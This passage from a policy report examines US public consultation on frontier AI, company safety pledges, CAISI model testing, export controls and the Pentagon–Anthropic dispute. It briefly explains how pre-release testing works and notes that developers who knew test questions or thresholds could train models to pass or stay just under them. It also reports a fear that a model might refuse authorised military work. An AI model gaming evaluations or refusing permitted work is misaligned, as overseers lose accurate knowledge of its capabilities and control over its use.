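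Lundgren and Tallberg did not offer a rule that companies and government had worked out together. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, came closer, but it used a survey rather than an experiment. In March and April 2025, the researchers asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, while the US government and private firms each had moderate support.

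This result is mildly encouraging for people who want officials and companies to work together. But the question was about running AI systems, and it did not describe how a partnership would work or who else would have a say. The word "partnership" may also have made the option more appealing. Men and people with household incomes of at least $50,000 were more likely than others to prefer a public-private partnership to "none of the above", so the idea may appeal less to people who expect to gain little from AI.

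Other recent experiments address related questions. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied descriptions of AI companies and found that people trusted the companies more when they were open and communicated with the public. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a British experiment on the government's own use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Neither study tests whether people trust a company or a government more after the two have talked.

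Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by adapting the Belgian article into three versions. Officials would consult nobody about a new AI model in the first, only its developer in the second, and the developer together with independent scientists and consumer groups in the third. Researchers could also vary whether the company then delays the model. The results would show whether people care more about whom officials consulted or about whether officials got the company to act.

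### From people who read about it to the whole public

Everyone in these experiments reads about the consultation, while most people never hear of a real one. Suppose a state holds a forum on AI, 10% of residents hear of it, and their trust in the state government rises by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. If nobody else's trust changes, the state average rises by 0.05 points.

An ordinary statewide survey would miss a change that small, even if the forum had the effect its organisers hoped for on everyone who heard of it. If residents' answers varied as much as the Irish ratings of fairness, the average from a random sample of 2,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.11 points, more than twice the rise.

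Awareness can be much higher than 10%. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the country's Citizens' Assembly, which had debated abortion, and about half could correctly describe how such a body works. If two-thirds of people knew about a forum and it had the same effect on each of them, the average would rise by 0.33 points. But if the forum looked rigged, publicity would also spread the damage to more people. The people who hear of a forum may not be the ones it would reassure. In Ireland the gains came from people who distrusted politicians, and some of them may avoid political news.

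### How far the results apply to frontier AI

The direction of the findings is more likely to hold for AI than their size. Most participants rated an imaginary decision minutes after reading a neutral account of it. News about AI policy involves named politicians, whose supporters and opponents may make up their minds before they learn who attended a meeting. Reactions to a single article may also fade within days. The Swedish school experiments offer some reassurance because pupils decided what to do with real money, and participation raised fairness ratings by 0.15 and 0.27, about as much as in the imaginary cases.

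The effects of consulting interest groups seem to depend less on nationality than the effects of forums do. Rasmussen and Reher's main results held in the United States, Britain and Germany. The evidence on forums and referendums comes from Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, and the Irish were already familiar with citizens' assemblies. Americans who have never heard of them might find it odd for a few dozen strangers picked by lot to advise on AI.

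Subject matter is a bigger problem, because most people have some idea whether they want less plastic or a cheaper car, but few can tell whether a frontier model is safe to release. They might pay more attention to the process because they have little else to judge by. Or they might care less about balance between interest groups and more about whether competent scientists took part. Rasmussen and Reher told participants that policymakers might also have consulted experts, but did not vary this information, so their results cannot settle the question.

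It is also hard to say who wins when officials talk to AI companies. People who wanted AI development to slow down have probably lost if the talks produce a voluntary pledge, and the experiments suggest that even a well-balanced process would only partly ease their disappointment. If the talks delay a model, they have won and may not care which groups took part.

Participants in the experiments rated the account they were given and could not check whether the consultation had influenced anything. Beyers and Arras acknowledge that policymakers and journalists could therefore manipulate citizens through the way they describe a process. A government could invite companies, scientists and consumer groups in equal numbers to discuss a decision it had already made, and people who read about the consultation might well call it fair.

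## Company pledges and public comments, 2023 to 2025

When the federal government began to deal with frontier AI in 2023, company leaders met with officials in person, while most other people could only submit written comments to a docket. Companies also filed comments, and some advocacy groups got meetings, but the companies had bargaining power because officials wanted promises from them.

### How the White House obtained the pledges

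In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. On 21 July, Biden announced that these four companies and Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection had made eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on to them in September, and Apple in July 2024.

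The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological attacks or hacking. They also promised to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments, to help outsiders report flaws, and to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The other four promises, under the heading "Earning the Public's Trust", were to label AI-made content, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

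Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July wording covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies had therefore promised little about the products people were already using. A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals might never have released a model that the promises covered. The September version applied instead to any model stronger than the company's own best one.

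According to the White House's fact sheet for the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials had consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments, including those of Chile, Kenya and Japan. Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders earlier in July to discuss the risks of AI, but nothing in the fact sheet suggests that they saw a draft. It also does not mention asking Congress, the states or the public about the wording. The process resembled the business-only committee that did not impress readers in the Belgian experiment.

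Initial reactions were mixed. Meta's Nick Clegg called the commitments an important first step and a model for other governments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Common Dreams (2023), a progressive news site, reported that campaigners applauded the commitments but wanted enforceable rules. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies. They quoted James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, who said that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

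### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues tested Steyer's suspicion by scoring all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

To score the promise to help outsiders report flaws, for example, the researchers asked whether the company offered rewards for finding weaknesses in its AI and whether its existing reward scheme for software bugs included AI systems. Salesforce claimed credit for its scheme, but the researchers gave the company no point because it did not specify that the scheme covered AI.

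| Promise | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Help outsiders report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir scores zero on this promise in the text of the paper but gets full marks in one of the tables. Model weights were the weakest area by either figure.

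The companies' overall scores averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers.

The highest score in the table, for labelling audio and images, is inflated because companies that made neither automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84%, which was still better than companies did on any other promise.

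The low score for testing is more worrying, because testing was the first promise on the list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger the commitments named. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, examine their models. No company got a point for helping citizens understand what AI is and what it can do, though all 16 had promised to support such efforts.

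A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights very well but not disclose how, since a detailed description could help someone steal them. This explanation is less convincing for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, because outsiders need to know about the rewards for them to encourage reports.

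A high score means that a company's published conduct closely matched its pledge, but the company might have done the same things without signing. For example, every company got a point for describing what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the promises.

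### A baseline or a substitute for law

Supporters regard the pledges as a baseline for stronger measures. The White House said in July 2024 that Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, had built on them. Clegg's hope that other governments would follow was partly met in May 2024, when 16 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies' promises remained in place after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues' scoring also depended on the promises being in writing.

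Critics say the pledges served as a substitute for law. The Biden administration had presented them as a quick measure while Congress worked on legislation, and the companies had promised to follow them until regulation on the same issues took effect. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. Rost, who compared six ways of governing AI, describes voluntary commitments as the weakest design but the one that actually operates for the most capable systems. Wang and colleagues write that a public promise can make a company look active when it has changed nothing.

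The critics are right that federal policy relied on promises for longer than the Biden administration had said it would. Showing that the promises prevented a law is much harder. Congress had passed no such law before July 2023 and might well not have passed one even if the companies had refused to sign. Pledges and laws can also coexist. In 2024 the White House got promises from companies about AI-made sexual images, and the next year Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on the same subject.

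A stronger objection to the pledges' design is that the White House created no way for the public to check whether companies complied, even though public trust was one of the three stated aims. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, different promises for different kinds of company, and a public report from each signatory, perhaps six months after signing. Requiring such a report would be reasonable, since Anthropic already had a web page that matched its promises to its actions.

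It is unknown whether the pledges affected trust. The Pew survey of August 2024 found that most adults had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly a year after the first companies signed, but without an early 2023 result for the same question, we can't tell whether confidence had changed. The White House asked companies for voluntary promises again in its accord of September 2026.

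### How a federal request for comment works

The public's way of reaching officials is much older. A 1935 law created the Federal Register, a daily record of official notices that let citizens see what agencies were doing. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 added a duty to invite public comments on most binding rules. Since 2003, agencies have collected comments mainly through the website Regulations.gov.

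An agency first publishes a notice with background, a list of questions and a deadline. Anyone can reply, usually online or by post. Staff read the comments, remove material such as trade secrets, and post the rest. The agency then issues its rule or report.

If an agency makes a binding rule, a court may ask whether it considered the public comments. Tran and colleagues cite the researcher Love's argument that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A request for information usually leads to a report or plan, which is less likely to be challenged in court, so officials have less reason to explain what they did with the replies. Both AI consultations described below were requests for information.

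Officials also pay more attention to some comments than to others. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency staff, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Other research they review found that identical letters from mass campaigns had little measurable influence on rules, while businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence. An illustrator who writes that AI companies have copied their work may be right and have a lot at stake, but is unlikely to include data.

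### The 2024 consultation on open-weight models

Biden's executive order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to consult the public on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can study and adapt these models, but so can criminals, and a company cannot recall the weights after releasing them. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) examined who commented and how the agency responded.

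NTIA asked 52 questions and accepted answers from 20 February to 27 March 2024. It received 326 distinct comments. Individuals sent 241 of them, or 74%, and 81 of these people did not give their names. The rest included 30 from firms, 25 from think tanks and research groups, 17 from nonprofits and nine from trade associations. Most people answered only one or two questions, and a few sent tweets or artwork.

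Although most of the comments came from individuals, they were a poor sample of the public. Aaronson found that most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake, as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers, and that hardly any wrote as consumers. Most commenters favoured open models, though many mentioned risks. In a YouGov poll of 1,128 people the year before, 23% supported making powerful AI models open source, 47% were opposed and 30% didn't know. The poll question mentioned biological weapons and propaganda, which may have reduced support, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the commenters and the public disagreed.

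The agency did little to seek comments from other people. Its head, Alan Davidson, announced the consultation at one Washington policy organisation and promoted it at another, six days before the deadline. Aaronson found no evidence that NTIA held public meetings or worked with other groups to publicise the consultation, but acknowledges that it was not obliged to record every contact and may have done more.

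Aaronson's main complaint is that NTIA did not respond to commenters. Its July 2024 report did not describe who had commented or what they had said. The White House said that month that the report drew on "hundreds of public comments", but did not explain how individual comments had been used. In his March speech, Davidson had mentioned two lessons, that officials should compare the risks of open models with existing risks and that openness was a matter of degree. Aaronson found no other sign that the agency had used the comments. When Aaronson asked for an interview about the process, staff arranged a discussion and then cancelled it.

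NTIA concluded that open weights had many benefits, including more competition and better protection of users' data. Most commenters would have agreed, so the title *Talking to a Brick Wall* is not quite right to suggest that they lost. They may have persuaded the agency, or it may have reached the same view without them. Because NTIA never explained what it took from the comments, even people who got the answer they wanted had no reason to believe that commenting had helped.

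### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

Trump replaced Biden's order with one that called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on what the plan should contain. NITRD, the federal research office that hosts the responses, lists 10,068 of them. Tech Brew (2025) noted that Paul McCartney, New York's governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI's Sam Altman had written or signed comments.

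For several weeks, the public could read only the comments that commenters had published themselves. Three days after the deadline, the government had received more than 8,700 comments and posted none, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Several companies and industry groups had already published theirs, so early news coverage relied heavily on those comments. The White House (2025) released the full collection in late April, three months before the plan, and said the number of comments reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

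IFP, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the comments for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). The results let readers compare this docket with the one Aaronson studied.

| | Open-weight models, 2024 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | About five weeks | About five weeks |
| Comments | 326 | 10,068 |
| Share from individuals | 74% | About 93% |
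| Individuals who withheld their names | 34% | About 40% |
| What most individuals wrote | Support for open models | Concern about copyright |

About 95% of the individual comments on the Action Plan were about copyright, and many discussed artists, whose work companies had used without permission to train AI. Most were very short and hostile. The 721 comments from organisations covered far more subjects. Frontier developers wrote mainly about infrastructure, deregulation and America's place in the world, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

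Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, also used AI to classify the comments. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. The civil society group included individuals, universities and charities, but also trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. They read 45 comments more closely and found that technology companies mostly wanted light regulation and one national set of rules, whereas advocacy groups wanted accountability and ways for people to challenge harmful decisions. Anthropic was an exception, proposing mandatory testing of models if there was evidence that they posed serious national security risks.

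People chose whether to comment, so the comments can't be the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues describe. They are better evidence of who was organised or angry enough to respond. Most adults in the AP-NORC survey considered protecting workers a high priority, but that concern cannot have dominated the docket, because 95% of individuals wrote about copyright.

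Researchers have also given individuals less attention than organisations. Tran and colleagues left out most short submissions, IFP took its policy ideas from the 721 organisations, and Carvão and colleagues closely read 45 comments, all from organisations. One discarded comment called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. There are good practical reasons for these choices, since a two-line protest gives officials little to turn into policy. But it expresses an opinion, and a summary that leaves it out will make the public look calmer and more interested in energy permits than it was.

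The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP compared it with 755 comments from organisations, a slightly different count from IFP's. The plan matched common requests for AI education, data centres with enough energy, and cooperation between government and business. It also included priorities that few organisations had raised, such as keeping "woke AI" out of the federal government. It left out three common requests: a national privacy law, safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, and guidance on copyright, which nearly all the individual commenters had written about.

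The matches are weak evidence that comments shaped the plan. Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI before they asked for advice, and an administration with that goal would probably have wanted more data centres anyway. The omissions are also ambiguous. IAPP notes that the plan did not cover legislation, which may be why it left out a privacy law.

The companies' influence on policy toward state regulation is hard to trace. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for federal rules to override state AI laws. In the plan, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. IAPP treats this instruction as the administration's own idea, yet it gave the companies part of what they had requested. They may have persuaded officials, or officials may already have agreed with them. Republicans in Congress had also tried and failed to suspend state AI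 laws. A public record of which comments officials accepted, and why, would have helped settle the question.

### What an answer to the public could look like

The Australian government came closer to providing such a record. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno describe its consultation on safe and responsible AI, which ran from June to August 2023. The government received 510 written submissions, more than NTIA did, although the United States has over ten times as many people. Officials also held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Australians may have been keener to take part because of a scandal then in the news, over an automated system that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

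Five months after the consultation closed, the Australian government published a response that summarised the submissions and described its plans. Many respondents had asked for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards. It also replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still don't call Australia responsive, because they saw no real change in policy. That seems too harsh, since people who had asked for expert oversight got some of it and could read the government's reasons.

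People expect little from public consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across member countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in one. A written answer might raise that figure slightly even if officials rejected most requests, because people could see the reasons. Trump gave a reason on copyright in the speech announcing the Action Plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. But the plan itself contained no answer to the thousands of people who had written to the government about the subject.

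## The federal government as tester and customer of AI models

AI companies can offer officials their models, whereas people who answered the government's requests for comment could offer only their opinions. Federal officials test models before release and often buy from the same companies whose models they test. In 2026 the administration barred one supplier, Anthropic, from military work, and three months later it caused the company to withdraw its newest models for almost three weeks.

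### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that year it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes published their findings on the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

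In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department announced that CAISI would be industry's main contact in the federal government. It would sign voluntary agreements with companies, help them develop voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI models' abilities that might threaten national security.

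CAISI's name no longer includes the word "safety", but its testing has continued and grown. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

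### What happens in a test

NIST's announcement gives the outline of a test:

1. **The company hands over a model.** It often supplies a version with weakened safeguards or none. A public chatbot should refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing only that version would show how well it refuses, and little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.
2. **Officials examine it.** They look for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking. Experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.
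3. **Officials and the company share information.** The company may then fix a weakness, but NIST describes any such changes as voluntary. The public learns only what CAISI or the company chooses to publish.
4. **The company decides whether to release the model.** The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power of its own to block a release.

Companies sometimes hold a model back without being ordered to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough, which Anthropic itself will judge.

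### How officials halted two models anyway

The government can stop a release, though not through the testing agreements. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company would need a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to two models, Mythos and Fable. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

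Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. The company took both models offline and objected to how the government handled the matter, as Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

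This is the clearest example so far of federal officials making a frontier developer act against its wishes. Most Americans who worry about AI regulation fear that the government will do too little, so the news might have reassured them. But the government had not published its letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* analysed the order, and outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified it. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic itself as supporting a government power to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

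### The June order and the August framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of frontier models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. The administration shelved that draft after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about innovation, according to EY's *Executive order on “Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security”* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* notes that the president signed the shorter version in private, without the usual ceremony.

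Officials had 60 days to design the details with AI developers. On 4 August, White House staff went through the resulting framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order's terms are public in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, but the framework has not been released. Outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, chiefly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

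| Subject | Order of 2 June (official text) | August framework (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Who decides | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
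| Legal force | Voluntary, with no authority for compulsory licences or approval | Voluntary |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | A 30-day review, preferably of a nearly finished model |
| Confidentiality | Nondisclosure terms and protection for security and intellectual property | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model |

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release, which may come later still. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a company could give officials a single day and stay within the terms. Companies and the government choose the partners together, so officials can influence which businesses get a powerful new model first.

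The review might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Examiners then avoid studying a version that the company will soon change, but the company's staff may already have been running the model for weeks.

The order also moved influence away from CAISI, which it does not mention. The head of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are covered, while NIST's director is only one of the people the agencies must consult. This choice was defensible because the NSA knows far more about hacking than most civilian agencies do, but it was bad for public confidence because the NSA publishes little about its work.

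### The case for secrecy and its limits

Some secrecy is necessary. A company may refuse to lend out a model without safeguards if it expects leaks, because criminals and competitors would both like to have it. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon might help someone make one. Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them, and those who knew the threshold could aim to stay just below it.

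These are good reasons to hide the tests and the threshold, but they don't explain why the White House withheld the framework, which contains the rules for taking part. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order did not classify the framework. An official replied only that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". On 10 September, more than a month after the meeting, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

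Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Smaller developers have a practical complaint, because a start-up with a promising model would have to guess whether to submit it, while its largest competitors had gone through the rules with White House staff. Nobody outside the meeting could check whether the rules favoured the companies that attended.

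To the public, a model that officials examined for a month looks the same as one they never examined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised its public comparisons of American and Chinese models and its research on security weaknesses. But in June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter about the reported pause on 30 June.

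The government could disclose much more without helping an attacker. A public register could list each model that officials tested, the dates, the agencies involved, the broad subjects of the tests, and whether the company made changes afterwards. Companies might be embarrassed that they had to change a model, but readers could see whether testing ever makes a difference, which they can't learn from the figure of 40 evaluations.

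### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, the government can also exert power by refusing to buy. The best record of how it used that power is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes private emails and internal memoranda. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

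That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without human control. The two sides exchanged emails and draft contract terms for three months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
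| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California makes a preliminary ruling for Anthropic |
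| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the Pentagon's decision |
| 27 August | Lin gives final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In the law that Lin considered, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, so the label is much more serious than a decision to buy from another company. Hegseth had also threatened to do the reverse and use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

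The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Pentagon official Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement.

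The Pentagon also argued that it could not rely on Anthropic's products. The appeals court's majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse authorised military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people involved, and that surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

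Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. This rules out the feared scenario in which the company disables Claude during an operation. A future version could still be more restrictive, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. The government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed cooperation on Mythos, and according to news reports, the NSA had begun using the model.

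The two courts considered different laws, so their rulings do not conflict on every point. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the wider sanctions, which affected civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business. The appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

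The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic is much harder to defend, because weapons don't become less secure when, for example, a company that makes army boots uses Claude to answer customers' emails.

The litigation continues. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's judgment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought the full court would probably rehear that case, because the court had reversed three major pro-president rulings since 2018.

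The public knows more about these failed negotiations than about any successful test by CAISI, because Anthropic sued. The lawsuit also gave outsiders a way to comment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic, while AFPI says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government. As with comment dockets, the number of filers on each side doesn't measure public opinion.

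### Proposed federal shares in AI companies

The government could also become a part-owner of the AI companies it tests and buys from. Reports have raised this possibility, but it is still a proposal. There is a precedent in a related industry, as the government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised.

Government stakes in AI companies are attractive because taxpayers would share the profits if AI made a few companies enormously rich. Truck drivers who lost their jobs to AI would at least own a small part of those companies through their government. A government with a large stake could also ask questions that management would rather avoid.

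Owning shares in an AI company would give the government a financial reason to avoid safety delays. If it owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a delay that reduced the company's value by 2% would cost the government $1 billion. Officials might order the delay anyway, but each time they approved a model, people could reasonably wonder whether the money had influenced them. Giving up its voting rights as a shareholder would reduce political meddling in the company, but would not remove the financial motive.

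### When the tester is also a customer

Testing and buying can support each other. A customer that depends on a product wants to know its faults, and a large one can insist that the developer fix them. Even before the dispute, the Pentagon examined Claude more thoroughly than most businesses could.

A government that buys models may find it hard to keep its testing voluntary. TechTarget warns that businesses with federal contracts may feel obliged to take part in the June order's review. EY says compulsory approval of models would probably require an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions for its own suppliers. A company that saw the sanctions on Anthropic might therefore hesitate to refuse a review, even if nobody threatened it.

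The NSA is in an especially awkward position because it decides which models the review covers, reportedly uses frontier models itself, and belongs to the department that declared one of the companies making them a security risk. If it found that a new model was unusually good at breaking into phones, the public would probably want phone makers to repair the weaknesses, while an intelligence agency might want to leave some unrepaired for spying. If the findings were classified, citizens could not tell which course the government had chosen.

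CAISI has a milder conflict of interest, since the Commerce Department expects it both to examine AI companies and to promote American innovation. Moving more of the testing to outsiders, such as the private auditors in the September accord, would reduce the government's conflicts but not the companies' influence over their examiners. States have a smaller conflict of interest when they set safety conditions for the AI they buy.

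Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. That is a strong argument about who should command soldiers, but a weaker one about mass surveillance, where officials wanted freedom to use AI on the people they represent and an unelected executive was arguing for a limit. Amodei had no mandate from the public either. Congress could represent citizens better by debating both uses openly and writing the limits into law, which would bind every supplier and every president.

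## The White House accord of September 2026 and its task force

Congress has written no such limits, and in the autumn of 2026 the White House again turned to company promises. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short agreement on how the companies should check their own models. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

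### Who came and who signed

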